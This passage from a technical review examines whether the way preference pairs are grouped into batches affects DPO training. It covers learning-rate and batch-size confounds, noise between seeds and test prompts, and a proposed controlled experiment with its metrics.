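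Cutting sequences to equal length can create a similar artifact. Some speech software cuts every sequence in a batch to the length of the shortest. With this method, grouping by length let the model train on about 4.4 times as many tokens from the same data. Song and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by padding short sequences instead.

### Batch size and learning rate

Comparing batch sizes cannot substitute for comparing batch makeup, because a larger batch means either fewer updates in one epoch, as explained earlier, or more data in a fixed number of updates. For example, *WorldPM* (2025) reports that larger batches improved preference models at an equal number of training steps, and that the gains continued up to batches of 40,000. Over the same number of steps, a run with batches of 40,000 uses four times as many examples as one with batches of 10,000, so the gain could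 come from the extra data.

The best learning rate also depends on batch size. In a study of GRPO, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts slowed learning per response when the learning rate stayed the same. Raising the rate by a factor of √2 made the two learning curves nearly match. Without that adjustment, the slower learning would have looked like an effect of batch size alone.

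Published DPO settings vary so much that results from different papers provide little evidence about batches. The last column of this table shows the step size per pair, which is the learning rate divided by the batch size.

| Run | Learning rate | Batch size | Step size per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolTulu, version 1130 (1.7 billion parameters) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SmolTulu, version 1207 (1.7 billion) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 16 × 10⁻⁹ |
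| Tulu 3 (8 billion) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Tulu 3 (70 billion) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Olmo 3 Think (32 billion) | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The settings come from *SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024), *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), which all used the length-normalized form of DPO.

Alrashed argues that small models reason better with a high ratio of learning rate to batch size. After DPO, version 1130 scored 51.6% on GSM8K and version 1207 scored 44.7%. But the two versions also started from different supervised models, which scored 49.0% and 42.8%, so 6.2 points of the final 6.9-point gap existed before DPO. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, the gap shrank during DPO from 13.2 points to 11.1.

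Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, searched over batch sizes from 32 to 256 for several preference methods, including their own, TPO. (TPO combines a preference loss on two responses with a supervised loss on a third, better one.) The best batch size grew with the dataset:

| Training examples | Best batch size | Updates in one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32 | 156 |
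| 10,000 | 32 | 313 |
| 20,000 | 64 | 313 |
| 60,000 | 128 (256 for TPO) | 469 (234 for TPO) |

The dataset grows twelvefold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the number of updates at most triples, so the models may have needed a certain number of updates rather than a certain batch size. The trend is also less regular than it looks in the table, because Saeidi and colleagues list batch sizes of 128 for 20,000 examples and 64 for 40,000 among the settings for their final TPO runs.

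The amount of optimization matters even at a fixed batch size. *Olmo 3* reports that performance rises with more preference tuning and then falls, and that the peak differs between tasks. A grouping that slows learning could therefore help a run that trains too long and hurt one that stops too early. This is the main reason to test every grouping at several learning rates, since grouping can change the speed of learning considerably under Adam.

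### Splitting one batch into different microbatches

Saeidi and colleagues also kept the total batch size at 256 and changed only how eight GPUs divided it. Each GPU processed either two examples at a time over 16 accumulation steps, or four at a time over eight steps. They tried this with three versions of TPO, each using a different response as the preferred one.

| TPO version | Two examples per GPU | Four examples per GPU |
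|---|---|---|
| Second-best response preferred | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| Third-best response preferred | 42.4 | 40.8 |
| Fourth-best response preferred | 39.4 | 38.2 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that smaller microbatches can hurt instruction following, but in their results the smaller microbatches had higher win rates on Arena-Hard every time.

The differences are too small to support either conclusion. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 42% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference had the same sign in all three versions, but they used the same test prompts and similar training data, so the three results are not independent. In theory, a separable loss gives the same update however the software splits the batch, apart from rounding errors. A real difference would suggest that the software averages some part of the loss within each microbatch, as it might with TPO's supervised term.

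### Noise from test prompts and from training

AlpacaEval 2, the most common benchmark in these studies, has 805 prompts. If a model wins on 30% of them, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 805) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. This treats every prompt as a win or a loss. Graded scores from the judge can make the error somewhat smaller.

Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the noise in the difference between their win rates, because both tend to win on the easy prompts and lose on the hard ones. The reduction depends on how often exactly one of the two wins. If two models with 30% win rates had unrelated results, that would happen on 42% of prompts, and the difference would have a standard error of 2.3 points. If it happens on only 10% of prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points. Papers that report only the two overall win rates don't give enough information to calculate this.

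Adding test prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, repeated one recipe with different seeds, which changed the data order and the starting values of the added parameters. The scores varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar for test questions. If the same held for AlpacaEval 2, the total standard error for one run with a 30% win rate would be about 3.6 points, larger than many of the gains in earlier sections.

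Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured how much DPO results on GSM8K vary between seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.61 points across three seeds but 2.27 points in another set of five DPO runs, so a few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Two seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

Li also found a bug that would ruin an experiment on grouping. PyTorch's distributed data sampler uses seed 0 by default, and Li's software didn't pass it another seed. Three DPO runs with supposedly different seeds therefore used the same data order and all scored exactly 51.18%. A grouping experiment should record which pairs enter each update, to catch both this bug and any sampler that reshuffles the arranged batches.

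### Pairing runs by seed

When two treatments use the same seed, subtracting one result from the other removes the random variation they share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared scores before and after DPO this way, using five seeds. The five paired gains averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

Pairing runs by seed can even reveal an effect that is unclear from the averages. Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertMuon-Compass*, compared optimizers for pretraining, not preference optimization. They trained on the same 4,000 single-language batches, either shuffled or arranged in long blocks of one language. In the blocked runs, their optimizer's average loss was 0.023 lower than a rival's. Losses varied by about 0.046 between seeds, so an unpaired comparison would have been inconclusive. But their optimizer had the lower loss on seven of eight seeds,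 and a paired test gave p = 0.016.

The same study shows why batches need to be shuffled and why more than one optimizer should be tested. Arranging the batches in blocks raised the loss from about 4.41 to between 5.45 and 5.49. The optimizers' losses differed by at most 0.005 on shuffled batches, but by up to 0.04 on blocked ones.

Smaller effects need more seeds to detect. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment with three seeds has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 5 points at the usual 5% significance threshold. The same chance requires an effect of about 2.5 points with five seeds, 1.7 with eight and 1.1 with 16.

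Runs are harder to pair when the treatment is how examples are grouped into batches, because regrouping changes the order of the data. DPO starts from a trained model, so much of the random variation between runs comes from that order. The experimenter can preserve most of it by dividing the dataset into blocks and regrouping preference pairs only within each block.

### A decisive DPO experiment

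A suitable experiment could use 58,880 pairs from UltraFeedback and batches of 128, which gives 460 updates in one epoch. For each seed, the software shuffles the pairs once and cuts the list into 23 blocks of 2,560 pairs. Each block supplies 20 batches, which the software builds in one of four ways:

- Random batches ignore the content of the pairs.
- Similar-prompt batches each come from one of 20 equal clusters of prompts, based on text embeddings.
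- Balanced batches each contain six or seven pairs from every cluster, with the same mix of easy and hard pairs.
- Difficulty-matched batches come from sorting the block by a fixed measure, such as held-out DPO loss, and cutting it into 20.

The software then shuffles the order of the batches within the block. Every run uses the same pairs, starting model, β, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. Between groupings, no pair moves by more than 19 updates, about 4% of the run. Smaller blocks would control timing more tightly but make the clusters less uniform. Similar prompts may also have responses of similar length, so a fifth grouping by length alone would help to distinguish an effect of topic from an effect of length.

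Each grouping needs to be tested with at least three learning rates and three optimizers: plain gradient descent, Adam, and Adam with gradient clipping. Plain gradient descent needs much higher learning rates than Adam, so each optimizer should have its own range. Picking the best rate and measuring its score on the same runs would favor rates that did well by chance. Vaidya and colleagues avoided this by choosing learning rates on two seeds and comparing methods on eight others.

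With ten seeds, the design needs 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 360 runs. Mahadik and colleagues trained nine 4-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback in 72 GPU-hours, or about 8 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the 360 runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, a third of what their whole study used for training. They also found that rankings of settings 30% of the way through UltraFeedback training had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings, so an experimenter could drop clearly bad learning rates early.

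The experiment also needs a positive control, a case where grouping should matter. RPO and β-DPO are good candidates because both losses depend on the makeup of the batch. For RPO, each GPU has to process several pairs at a time. With one pair per GPU, as in Mahadik and colleagues' runs, the comparison matrix has a single entry and RPO reduces to DPO.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
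| Grouping changes the results of RPO or β-DPO, but not of standard DPO | Any effect on standard DPO is too small for the experiment to detect |
| Grouping matters with Adam but not with plain gradient descent | The optimizer causes the effect |
| Grouping matters at a shared learning rate, but not when each grouping has its best rate | Grouping changes only the speed of learning |
| Grouping matters even at the best rates, with every optimizer | The sequence of updates leads to a different solution |
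| Grouping changes nothing, even with RPO and β-DPO | The experiment may be too insensitive |

### What to measure besides win rate

A single win rate could miss an effect of grouping or make a change in style look like an improvement. The experiment should also record:

- held-out DPO loss and the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly, by topic and by difficulty
- the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, which reveal likelihood displacement
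- the length of the model's answers
- scores on mathematics, factual questions and precise instructions, and refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts
- the length of each batch gradient, how much it varies between batches, and how often clipping shortens it
- the variation between seeds, since a grouping could make training more reliable without improving the average

Held-out loss is not enough to compare settings because, as noted earlier, it correlates only weakly with benchmark scores. Mahadik and colleagues also found that chat benchmarks mostly agreed on which settings were best, whereas tests of fixed skills hardly agreed with one another. Two judge models ranked settings almost identically when the trained models had at least 1.7 billion parameters (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but disagreed at 0.6 billion (−0.27). An experiment on very small models would take less compute,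 but its results might depend on which judge is used. An experiment also has to use the same judge throughout. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) warns that scores from its own DPO tests are comparable only within a table, because the checkpoints and evaluation software changed between them.

Measuring many outcomes also creates more chances for a false positive. Comparing three groupings with random batches on ten outcomes takes 30 tests, and one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. Li corrected for this when comparing 19 alternatives with DPO by lowering the threshold to 0.0026. One alternative, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points with p = 0.013, which passes the usual threshold but not the corrected one. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by naming one main outcome and one main comparison before training begins.
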